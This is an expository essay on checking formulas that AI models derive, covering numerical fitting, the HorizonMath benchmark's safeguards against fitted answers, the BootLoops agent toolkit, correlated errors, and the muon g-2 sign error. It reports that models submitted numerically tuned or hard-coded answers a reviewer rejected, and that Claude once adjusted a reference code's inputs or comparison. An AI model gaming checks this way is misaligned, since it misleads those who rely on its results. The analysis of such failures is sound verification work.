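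Fitting at several points also takes less computation. Barrera and colleagues estimate that fitting 1,000 functions at a single point might take 10,000 digits, whereas 100 digits at each of 100 points contain about the same information. *Toward the Analytic Bootstrap of Energy Correlators* (2025) also uses lattice reduction, the type of method that includes LLL, because it needs fewer digits than PSLQ when there are several points.

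In their largest two-loop example, Barrera and colleagues fitted 633 functions using 28-digit values of the integral, which they had computed at 332 points. Each point took 5.4 hours of processor time, and the lattice reduction took another 9.4 hours. The fit worked only after they used a symmetry of the integral to shrink the list of functions. They had also left out two algebraic expressions that a singularity analysis had suggested might appear in the answer. If the answer had needed either expression, they would have expected the algorithm to find no relation, or one that changed with the precision or the choice of points.

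### Fitted answers in HorizonMath

HorizonMath, the benchmark of mostly unsolved problems released in March 2026, withholds digits to discourage fitting. A closed-form problem gives the model a constant's definition and at most five significant figures of its value, while the grader compares up to 20 decimal digits. Wang and colleagues provide the short value because mathematicians also use rough numbers for guidance. They left out classes of problems that PSLQ could solve directly.

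The models try to fit the short value. In its reasoning about the volume of a knot, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried small multiples of a special function at π/3, π/5 and π/7, found no match and submitted a wrong guess. Withholding digits is less effective against a model that can run code, because such a model can compute more digits from the definition. By the counting argument, four constants with coefficients up to 10,000 can match almost any number to 20 digits.

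A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, therefore reviews each submission against eight prohibitions. Besides infinite series, numerical integration, root-finding and hard-coded values, they cover:

- rewriting the problem's own series under another name, such as a hypergeometric function;
- circular identities, such as obtaining Euler's constant from a function whose definition involves it;
- target digits hidden in an enormous fraction or a similar exact number;
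- coefficients that seem to have been tuned to the digits, such as √30261/26.

Conjectures with small whole numbers or simple fractions are allowed even without a proof. This fits the counting argument, because small coefficients make an accidental match unlikely.

One rejected submission added π/104 to a hypergeometric function. Another used the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1,813,961. The product of 11, 146 and 1,813,961 is about 3 billion, so a search could choose these integers to match nine or ten digits of almost any number, but probably not 20. A 20-digit comparison should therefore catch most fits of this size by itself. Wang and colleagues list the second submission among those that passed the initial numerical screen, which may mean its reference value had fewer verified digits.

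The reviewer can also reject a correct formula. For example, 17π⁴/360 is the true value of the sum that Au-Yeung noticed, but its coefficient might look tuned to someone who had never seen a proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer may reject valid answers or miss loopholes.

The table shows the results for eight of the nine models. The last column counts answers that matched numerically but broke one of the rules.

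| Model | Solved, out of 113 | Previously unsolved | Matched but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Without the reviewer, GPT-5.4 Pro's score could have risen from 8 to 51. Some of the rejected answers integrate the definition numerically instead of fitting a formula.

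Four of the six new results are closed forms, and the other two improve a known bound. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve the elliptic integral whose value is about 1.77425:

I₀ = Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula agrees with the numerical value to 140 digits. With these two constants fixed in advance, coefficients up to 8 allow only 4,913 combinations, so the match can't be accidental. The benchmark paper also derives the formula from standard identities for elliptic integrals, so this answer doesn't depend on the digits alone. Experts verified all six results.

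### How BootLoops finds a closed form

Schwartz's BootLoops toolkit, released in October 2026, combines fitting with tests at held-out points. Claude runs as an agent that issues commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. It plans each calculation and writes new routines when the toolkit lacks one, but deterministic programs compute every number and symbol. Claude therefore could not affect the result directly by inventing a digit, though a bug in a program it wrote still could.

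For most of the Feynman integrals, the calculation has five stages:

1. Find every place where the integral can become singular, using only its diagram.
2. Work out which kind of function the answer needs, and write down the most general allowed combination with unknown coefficients.
3. Apply exact constraints such as symmetries, which leave 100 to 1,000 unknowns and sometimes determine the whole answer.
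4. Compute the integral to high precision at sample points to constrain the remaining unknowns.
5. Identify the constants with PSLQ or LLL.

Schwartz accepts an integer relation only if its coefficients are far smaller than the available digits could support and the relation stays the same at two working precisions. As a control, the program must also recover a relation planted in the data. If no relation is found below a stated size, the constant stays in the answer as an explicit integral. HorizonMath would reject such an answer, so the two projects use different definitions of a closed form.

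The complete formula F then has to pass a separate test. At every held-out point sₖ, it must satisfy

|F(sₖ) − I(sₖ)| / |I(sₖ)| < 10⁻³⁰

where I(sₖ) is a numerical value of the integral that played no part in the derivation. The formula has to pass at two working precisions.

The reference values usually come from auxiliary-mass flow, the method AMFlow implements. It gives the particles in the diagram an extra mass, starts where that mass is very large and the integral is easy, and follows a differential equation until the extra mass is zero. This requires a reduction, an algebraic step that expresses a large family of integrals in terms of a few basic ones. The reference values and the fit use separate reductions, so an error in either should show up as a mismatch.

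### The thirty integrals

Schwartz reports that all thirty integrals passed. Fifteen were already in the literature, and he found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. The published formulas for the known integrals were used only in the final comparison, and all fifteen results matched them. Fitting and analytic constraints produced 24 of the thirty results, and the other six came from solving the integrals' differential equations.

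The paper lists how many digits agree for each integral, but for four of them the main figure does not measure agreement with a separate numerical calculation:

| Integral | Main figure | What it measures | Separate numerical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massless double box | exact | Coefficients match the published formula | at least 89 digits |
| Three-loop ladder | at least 461 digits | Agreement with the published formula | 72 digits |
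| Three-loop threshold banana | 195 digits | Identification of the closed form in ball arithmetic | 47 digits |
| Four-loop threshold banana | 197 digits | Identification of the closed form in ball arithmetic | 45 digits |

The diagrams are named for their shapes. For the two threshold bananas, the separate check uses a differential equation obtained through integration by parts. All four pass the thirty-digit requirement, but by much smaller margins than 195 or 461 digits would give. A three-loop diagram for the scattering of light by light has the smallest margin in the list, with 33 to 72 digits.

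The total of thirty also depends on how one counts. Two entries are higher-order terms in ε of integrals already on the list. The sunrise, a two-loop diagram, appears separately for several choices of masses, and one of the new integrals covers only a line of energies and angles instead of the full range.

### What a probability of 10⁻³⁰ covers

Schwartz writes that two independently computed numbers have about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of agreeing to thirty digits by coincidence, and he treats each acceptance as a hypothesis test at that level. This is reasonable for a wrong formula whose values are unrelated to the integral. Even a search through a billion such formulas would have only about a 10⁻²¹ chance of a false match.

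The 10⁻³⁰ figure applies only at held-out points, since a fitted formula matches the points used to find it. It also doesn't apply to formulas that are nearly right for a mathematical reason, such as π/8 for the infinite cosine product. Such a near-identity is less likely to hold at several points of a function with varying masses and energies, but the figure still doesn't estimate that risk.

Most importantly, the figure covers only q, the chance of coincidence in the Bayesian formula, but not c, the chance of a shared error. Auxiliary-mass flow supplies both the sample values for the fit and, with a separate reduction, the reference values for the test. If the program had a fault that changed every value the same way, the formula would fit the wrong numbers and then match them at the held-out points to a hundred digits. The same would happen if someone assigned the wrong mass to one line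 of the diagram before both calculations. To catch such setup mistakes, BootLoops has a program that compares the integral with its diagram before any reduction starts.

The fifteen known integrals provide better evidence about shared errors, because other people derived the published formulas. All fifteen results agreed, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that gave a wrong formula 18 percent of the time would still get all fifteen right about once in twenty attempts. The new integrals may also be harder than the known ones, which would make errors more likely. This evidence therefore justifies much less confidence than the 10⁻³⁰ figure would suggest, but it also covers mistakes the thirty-digit test can't detect.

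Schwartz says that the evidence for these formulas is numerical and is not a symbolic proof. He discloses that AI wrote the toolkit, apart from the modified public programs, and helped write the paper. He also discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, funded the project without endorsing its results.

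## How independent the reference calculation is

The chance c that a wrong formula matches its reference because of a shared error depends on how independent the two calculations are.

Two calculations are independent if they fail together no more often than chance would produce:

P(both wrong) = P(formula wrong) × P(reference wrong)

Suppose the formula is wrong for 10 percent of problems and the reference calculation for 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.5 percent of problems, but the figure could be as high as 5 percent if they tend to fail on the same problems.

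Two wrong calculations usually give different numbers, so the check still detects a mismatch. c, the probability that a wrong formula matches the reference, is the probability that the reference is also wrong multiplied by the probability that both then give the same wrong value. If the errors are independent, the first probability is the reference's usual error rate, 5 percent here, and the second is tiny. A common cause of error raises both. If the reference is wrong in 30 percent of the cases where the formula is wrong, and the two values match in half of those cases, c is 15 percent.

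Using different code or a different method does not guarantee independence, since programs as separate as SubTropica and pySecDec can miss the same terms.

### A scale of separation

A swinging rod shows what different kinds of reference can reveal. A uniform rod of length L hangs from one end and swings without friction after someone releases it at an angle θ₀ = 60° from the vertical. The problem is to find its period T. With time in units of √(2L/3g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, a derivation could have four lines:

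1. θ″ = −sin θ (the equation of motion)
2. T = 4 ∫₀^θ₀ dθ / √(2 cos θ − 2 cos θ₀) (from conservation of energy)
3. T = 4 ∫₀^(π/2) dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with k = sin(θ₀/2) (after a change of variable)
4. T = 4K(k), where K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind

The correct period is 6.743. The table lists six reference calculations, from least to most independent, and gives for each one a mistake that the calculations above it would miss.

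| Reference calculation | Mistake it can reveal | Period with that mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Line 4 coded a second time | A typing slip in one program | varies |
| Quadrature of line 3 | The wrong elliptic integral, E(k), in line 4 | 5.870 |
| Quadrature of line 2 | k = sin θ₀ in line 3 | 8.626 |
| Solving line 1 in small time steps and timing a full swing | A factor of 2 instead of 4 in line 2 | 3.372 |
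| Simulating the rod as a row of small linked masses | All the mass at the rod's end in line 1 | 8.258 |
| An established mechanics code by other people | The same mistake, if the model also built it into its own simulation | 8.258 |

A reference calculation cannot reveal a mistake made before its starting point. If line 3 has the wrong k, quadrature of that line also gives 8.626, however precisely it is computed. Even the established code cannot show that the question was misread. If the rod should have hung from a point a quarter of the way along, every calculation in the table is for the wrong pendulum.

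A more independent reference calculation is often less accurate. A row of ten equal masses has a period about 0.13 percent shorter than a continuous rod, so the simulation could miss an error of that size. Quadrature of line 3 easily gives fifteen digits. A checker can use quadrature to test the last step precisely and the simulation to test the physics.

An established code also predates the result it is used to check, so nobody can have adjusted the code to match that result. But the user can still adjust the code's inputs or the comparison, as Claude did in Schwartz's collision project.

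Prygarin and Madjuogang Sandeu (2026), in *The next-to-next-to-leading order BFKL eigenvalue at odd conformal spin*, used two references that differed in how independent they were. Their formula applies to a highly symmetric theory related to the theory of the strong force, and it covers every odd whole number n. They found the rules for its coefficients by fitting values they had extracted from an integrand published by other physicists. At n = 101, which they had held out of the fit, the rules gave all 4,538 coefficients exactly. But the coefficients used for this test came from the same integrand, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the integrand itself.

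The formula also matched values from the Quantum Spectral Curve, a different way of solving the theory, at every odd n computed up to 91. This comparison covers only one point for each n, but it tests the integrand as well as the fit.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any output that matched, which is the same reasoning behind a numerical check. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

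Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The programs applied fifteen geometric conditions to radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

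The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

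A shared education does not seem to explain this, because many joint failures involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. That Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so by chance the two would most likely never have failed on the same input.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 5×10⁻⁷, so at limited precision two different angles can appear equal. Ordinary slips, such as a wrong array index, also occurred in several programs, but Knight and Leveson classed them as uncorrelated. The shared faults tended to be subtler misunderstandings of geometry or numerical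 analysis.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown. Let d(x) be the fraction of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs by randomly chosen authors both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

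P(both fail) = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes them fail together more often than that.

Two programs can fail together much more often when failures are concentrated on certain inputs. Suppose the average program fails on 1 percent of inputs. If 1 percent of programs fail on each input, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If instead half the programs fail on each of 2 percent of inputs and none fail on the rest, the average is the same, but two programs fail together on 50 inputs in 10,000.

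*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by different methods and shows that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. In the example, suppose a second method also fails half the time, but on a separate 2 percent of inputs. The two methods then never fail together, whereas independent methods sometimes would. A good reference is therefore one whose difficult cases are easy for the derivation, and vice versa.

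### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment's programs as casual classroom work with too little testing. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average. The figure was 27 percent in one of the critics' own experiments, though its inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

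The critics also cited a six-program study in which identical faults were rare. But different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that anyone had tested those six programs for independent failure. A NASA group that included one of the critics did run such a test on 20 programs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that matters more for numerical checks. He argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the simultaneous errors are similar. Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, because a system that cannot reach a majority has also failed. In a numerical check, however, two different wrong numbers produce a mismatch, which is the desired outcome. Two programs could therefore have agreed on a wrong output for at most the 1,255 inputs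 that caused joint failures.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), that the assumption of independence was untenable. They found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

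In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

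Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A second program with the same mistake would produce the same wrong radius to every digit, so comparing the two results would not reveal the error.

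Writing programs in different languages often didn't stop them from sharing failures. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. Taking the majority answer from three programs gave only 43 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and 27 percent when one model wrote all three. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

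Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, had almost no effect. Asking the same model to "do it another way" may therefore add little independence unless the checker specifies a different method. The models tested included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are much less capable than current models, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

### Wrong answers that language models share

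In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model may be more likely to repeat the mistakes that the first still makes.

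*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

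The choice of models can matter a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a broader measure on difficult science questions, counting every comparison in which at least one model was wrong. Across four example pairs, the share of these comparisons in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent. Some of this overlap comes from wrong options that most models tend to choose.

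Models' confidence may not help detect an error they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. Most of the wrong answers they shared were high-confidence. Shared wrong answers were also more common than each model's general preference for certain options would predict, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the three Claude models.

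These percentages can't be used as estimates of c. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, whereas a derivation can produce any number of wrong formulas, so two unrelated mistakes would almost never give the same value. But some wrong formulas, such as a textbook result that does not quite apply, are as tempting as a good distractor. The experiments with code are closer to numerical checking because the programs had to compute their outputs, but they too compare several attempts at the same task. A derivation and its reference calculation usually involve different tasks, so they can share mistakes only in the parts they have in common, such as reading the problem.

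### Is quadrature independent whoever types it?

One could argue that little of this evidence applies to quadrature. A typical call contains only an integrand and its limits, and other people wrote and tested the routine years ago. A mistake in integration by parts cannot affect the numerical result, and a typing mistake in the integrand would hide an error in the derivation only if it produced exactly the same wrong value. So it should hardly matter whether the call was typed by a person or by the model that derived the formula. Schwartz calls numerical evaluation of an integral an independent check on its closed form. His toolkit keeps pySecDec and FIESTA because they share no code with its other programs.

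The argument is largely right when the problem gives the integral. If the rod problem had supplied line 2 and asked for a closed form, quadrature of that line would reveal either of the mistakes in lines 3 and 4, no matter who ran the quadrature. The main remaining risk is that the model copies the integral wrongly before doing both calculations, which a person can rule out by reading one line.

Even then, the same feature of an integral can defeat both the derivation and the quadrature. Consider

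∫₀¹ [1 + (1/π) w / ((x − x₀)² + w²)] dx

with w = 10⁻⁸ and x₀ = 1/√2. The second term is a very narrow peak with an area of almost exactly 1, so the integral is 2. A model might drop that term because w is so small and give the answer 1. Quadrature with a thousand equal strips nearly misses the peak and gives 1.0003. The two results agree to within 0.03 percent, and both are about half the true value. A routine with a proven error bound would protect against this, because it could not report 1.0003 with a small error.

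The argument is much weaker when the problem is stated in words, because the model first has to work out which integral to compute. If it mistakenly treats the rod as a point mass at the end, its closed form and the quadrature of its integral both give 8.258. Mistakes about the physics made up more than half of the errors that Xu and colleagues classified, and quadrature would repeat any that affected the integral. A short program doesn't protect against them either, since the coding agents' circle mistake needs only one wrong formula.

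When a problem is stated in words, it matters who sets up the integral. A person or another model could write it from the original question without seeing the derivation. The evidence on shared errors suggests that a second model would still repeat some of the first model's mistakes, so a simulation that starts from more basic physics may be a stronger check than a second quadrature.

None of these experiments measures c for a derivation and a quadrature reference. A direct test would collect wrong derivations, have a model write the quadrature for each from the original question, and count how often the quadrature gives the same wrong value. If 300 wrong derivations produced no match, c would be below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that c is below one in a million would take about three million wrong derivations with no match. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification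 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli identify the same obstacle for safety-critical software, where failures must be so rare that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently.

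## Conventions and assumptions shared by derivation and check

Numerical integration can confirm the value of an integral, but not that the integral is the right one for the problem. Suppose the problem is to find the probability of eight heads in ten tosses, in any order, of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A model that overlooks "in any order" would set up the integral for one particular sequence and correctly evaluate it as 1/495. Numerical integration would also give 1/495, however precisely it was computed. The right answer is 1/11, 45 times larger, because eight heads can fall in 45 orders.

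This is a common-mode error, one mistake that enters both the derivation and the reference calculation, so that they agree and are both wrong.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Many common-mode errors involve a convention, a choice that doesn't affect the physics as long as everyone makes it the same way, such as which electric charge to call positive. Errors arise when someone puts a number from one convention into a formula written in another. The table lists some typical errors. Its last two rows refer to the rod that swings from 60°, whose correct period is 6.743.

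| Source | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Metric sign | Using p² = m² where the metric requires p² = −m² | Wrong sign in some terms |
| Fourier normalization | Leaving out 1/2π when transforming back | 6.28 times too large |
| State normalization | Treating particle states normalized to 2E as if normalized to 1 | Wrong by 2E for each particle |
| Subtraction scheme | Using MS where the problem means MS-bar | A leftover constant of 1.95 |
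| Units | Putting a Gaussian charge into a Heaviside–Lorentz force law | 12.6 times too small |
| Symmetry factor | Counting two identical photons as different | Twice too large |
| Branch choice | Taking ln(−1) as −iπ instead of iπ | Wrong sign of the imaginary part |
| Library default | Passing k to a routine that expects k² | Period of 7.416 |
| Shared approximation | Replacing sin θ with θ | Period of 6.283 |

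Many calculations in particle physics produce a term 1/ε, which becomes infinite in four dimensions, together with the constant ln 4π − γ ≈ 1.95. The MS subtraction scheme removes only the infinite term, while MS-bar also removes the constant. Schwartz reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini all failed to resolve a stray log(4π) of this kind.

Whether a check catches one of these slips depends on what the result is compared with. The elliptic-integral routine in the Python library mpmath takes k² as its argument. If two programs both pass it k instead, both give the wrong period of 7.416, but quadrature of the original integral gives 6.743. The approximation sin θ ≈ θ is harder to catch. If the derivation and a time-stepping simulation both start from θ″ = −θ, both give 6.283, which is about 7 percent too short.

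### What the cosmic-string check leaves out

The power that a cosmic-string loop radiates in its Nth harmonic is

P = 32Gμ²/(π³N²) × I(N, α)

where G is Newton's constant and μ is the string's mass per unit length. Getting to a formula for P takes four steps:

1. Choose the shape and motion of the loop.
2. Work out the power radiated in each direction, which gives the prefactor and the integrand.
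3. Write the integral over all directions, I(N, α).
4. Find a formula for I(N, α).

Brenner and colleagues' prompt to the model and their scoring both start from the integral, so the check covers only step 4. If the 32 in the prefactor should have been 16, none of the roughly 600 candidates' scores would have changed.

Agreement with earlier work does not test the prefactor either. Storm and Scherrer (2024), in *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops*, derived a large-N formula for square loops, for which α = 90°:

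P ≈ 128Gμ²/(π²N²) × [γ + ln(πN)]

The approximate formula Deep Think found reduces to exactly this at 90°. The match is good evidence for I at large N, because the two derivations differ. But both papers multiply I by the same prefactor, which comes from Garfinkle and Vachaspati's original work.

Even the definition of α can cause errors. Storm and Scherrer point out that another paper on the same loops uses an opening angle that differs from theirs by a factor of 2. Someone who mixed up the two definitions would put the same wrong angle into both the formula and the integral, so the results would agree despite the error.

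The loop model is a larger assumption. The formula describes a flat, rectangular loop that collapses to a line as it oscillates, so a real string of this shape would run into itself. Storm and Scherrer use it as a stand-in because some simulations suggest that loops break up into nearly flat, nearly rectangular ones, and slightly distorted versions can avoid the collision. They say their most significant caveat is whether the results apply to real loops at all.

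The choice of model has a large effect on the answer. Calculations of the gravitational-wave background often assume that the power falls as N^(−4/3), which is typical of loops with cusps, points that momentarily reach the speed of light. Under that law, the power drops by a factor of 10,000 between N = 1 and N = 1,000, compared with about 150,000 for the square loop. Evaluating I cannot show which model is closer to the truth.

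A numerical check generally tests only the steps after the derivation and the simulation separate. Calculations that separate early can still share a later step, for example by using the same software. This happened in a well-known case from particle physics.

### The sign of a contribution to the muon's magnetism

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength slightly exceeds a simple theoretical value, and physicists call the relative excess a_μ. In 2001, an experiment at Brookhaven measured a_μ as about 0.00116592, 2.6 standard errors from the theoretical prediction. A real discrepancy would have meant that the standard model of particle physics was incomplete.

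One of the harder parts of the prediction is light-by-light scattering, in which photons interact through particles made of quarks. Its largest component comes from the neutral pion and two similar particles, all pseudoscalars. The pion's share is about 5.6×10⁻¹⁰, which is larger than the accuracy of 4×10⁻¹⁰ that the experiment was aiming for.

Three groups had independently found a negative sign for this contribution. Masashi Hayakawa and Toichiro Kinoshita calculated −5.560×10⁻¹⁰ in one model, with a statistical error of only 0.003×10⁻¹⁰. For a related particle, their paper *Hadronic Light-by-light Scattering Contribution to Muon g-2* used Monte Carlo integration with twenty rounds of five million points each.

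Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, did more of the work analytically and reduced the problem to a two-dimensional integral. With the same model they got +5.6×10⁻¹⁰, which is the same size as the old value but has the opposite sign. The wrong sign put the old value off by 200 percent, although its stated error was about 0.05 percent.

Knecht and Nyffeler also had evidence for their sign from a simpler case. If the pion has no internal structure, the contribution grows as C ln²Λ, where Λ is the energy at which the calculation stops. In *Hadronic Light-By-Light Scattering Contribution to the Muon g-2*, Knecht, Nyffeler and colleagues derived C by a largely separate method and got a positive value, 0.0248. The two-dimensional integral gave about 0.025. Bardeen and de Gouvea, who were outside the group, also reproduced the coefficient.

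### How the physicists found the error

Hayakawa and Kinoshita report in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution* that they first rechecked their calculation by repeating their original steps, and got the same wrong value.

Next they used their own numerical method to evaluate the integrals that Knecht and Nyffeler had published. This gave the old value with a plus sign, so the numerical integration was right and the disagreement had to come from an earlier stage. They then tried to derive those integrals themselves, using the algebra program FORM, and got the opposite sign.

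Hayakawa and Kinoshita had extracted a_μ in several ways, including the one that Knecht and Nyffeler used, and got the same answer each time. But they had always used the program FORM, whereas Knecht and Nyffeler had used REDUCE. Hayakawa and Kinoshita therefore ran a small test in both programs involving the epsilon tensor, which appears in the pion's interaction with two photons.

The computer algebra programs REDUCE and FORM gave opposite signs for the epsilon tensor multiplied by itself and summed over its four indices. Each index runs over the four dimensions of spacetime. The tensor is +1 or −1 when all four indices differ and zero otherwise, so the sum has 24 nonzero terms. In relativity, the metric multiplies each term by (+1)(−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, with one sign for time and three for space, so the sum is −24. REDUCE gave this result, but FORM gave +24 because it defines the tensor in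 a way that ignores the metric.

The algebra program FORM's handling of the epsilon tensor reversed the sign of the pion contribution, which contains a product of two epsilon tensors. FORM had worked well in Kinoshita's earlier calculations of the muon's magnetism, but that did not guarantee it would handle the epsilon tensor correctly. When Hayakawa and Kinoshita replaced the product with an explicit expression in terms of the metric, they got +5.560×10⁻¹⁰ for the pion contribution. The correction changed their estimate of the total light-by-light scattering contribution from −7.9×10⁻¹⁰ to about +9.0×10⁻¹⁰ and reduced the discrepancy with experiment from 2.6 to 1.6 standard errors.

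### Why so many calculations agreed

A second group had made a different mistake. Bijnens, Pallante and Prades report in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution* that they calculated the contribution twice, independently, within their collaboration. Both calculations had the correct sign on paper, but in both they made the same sign mistake when entering the overall normalization factor into the integration program. The results agreed with each other and with earlier work, so the group saw no reason to doubt them.

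An overall sign has only one wrong value, so two calculations that get the size of a result right and its sign wrong will agree, even if their mistakes have different causes. Agreement to many digits is therefore good evidence about the size of such a result but weak evidence about its sign. The same applies to other errors with few possible outcomes, such as a factor of two.

The muon calculation also shows how two mistakes can cancel. A 1985 paper by Kinoshita, Nižić and Okamoto gave the correct positive sign, but it contained the FORM error and a second sign error in the largest term. Kinoshita and others corrected the second error in 1995, but the FORM error remained, so the answer became wrong.

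### Starting the reference from the original definition

The most direct remedy is to split the two calculations at an earlier step. For the coin, a program can draw a random bias, toss the coin ten times and record whether exactly eight tosses are heads. A thousand repetitions should produce about 91 successes, whereas the mistaken answer predicts only two.

Such a reference is usually slower and less precise, but this often doesn't matter for checking conventions, because many convention errors change the answer by a sign, a factor of two or a power of π.

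Storm and Scherrer did something similar for loops that shrink as they radiate. They calculated the power from the two polarizations of the gravitational waves, then verified it with a calculation based on the string's energy and momentum. Both calculations start from the loop's motion instead of from I, so they can test the prefactor, but they still assume the same initial loop.

### Separate conventions, written down

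Another option is to do the second calculation with independently chosen conventions and convert only the final answer. The conversion can introduce new mistakes, so some mismatches will be false alarms. It helps to compare a quantity that doesn't depend on the conventions. The muon's anomalous magnetic moment, a_μ, is a good choice because it is a pure number that experiments can measure.

Changing a convention exposes a mistake only if the change affects it. Switching from FORM to REDUCE exposed the error in the muon calculation. Repeating the calculation with the opposite metric that some physicists use, with a minus sign for time and plus signs for space, would not have exposed it, because (−1)(+1)(+1)(+1) is also −1. The correct sum would still be −24, and FORM would still give +24.

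Writing the conventions down takes little effort. Knecht and Nyffeler state the signs of their metric, the definitions of their matrices and the sign of the epsilon tensor in a single sentence. They could not find the mistake in Hayakawa and Kinoshita's work because the earlier papers gave no analytic expressions for the intermediate steps.

Schwartz found that Claude kept reverting to textbook conventions even when he made it write down the ones to use. Also, if both calculations follow the same written list, any mistake in the list enters both. Where possible, each convention should therefore come with a small test that a program can run, such as checking that the epsilon sum is −24.

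### Comparing the full result with a known case

For the cosmic string, the known case is the total power of a square loop. Allen, Casper and Ottewill, in *Analytic Results for the Gravitational Radiation*, calculated total power from the surface that a loop sweeps out in spacetime, without splitting the radiation into harmonics. Their general formula for a family of loops gives, in the case of the square loop,

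16 × (1 + 1 + 2) × ln 2 = 64 ln 2 ≈ 44.36

in units of Gμ². If the prefactor is right, adding up P over all harmonics should give the same number. In each direction, the sum over N has a simple form:

Σ [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπe₁)] [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπe₂)] / N² = (π²/2)(1 − m)

where m is the larger of |e₁| and |e₂|. Dividing by (1 − e₁²)(1 − e₂²), integrating over the sphere and multiplying by 32/π³ gives 44.36, as it should. The first harmonic alone contributes 16.7.

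This comparison tests the prefactor and the definition of α, but only for one shape and only for the total. Allen and colleagues studied the same idealized loop, so the comparison does not test that idealization.

The comparison should also include units. Most papers on cosmic strings set the speed of light c to 1, but in ordinary units the total power is 44.36 Gμ²c. Forgetting the c would make the answer in watts 300 million times too small. Checking that the units combine to give a power would reveal the missing c, but not a missing factor of 2 or π.

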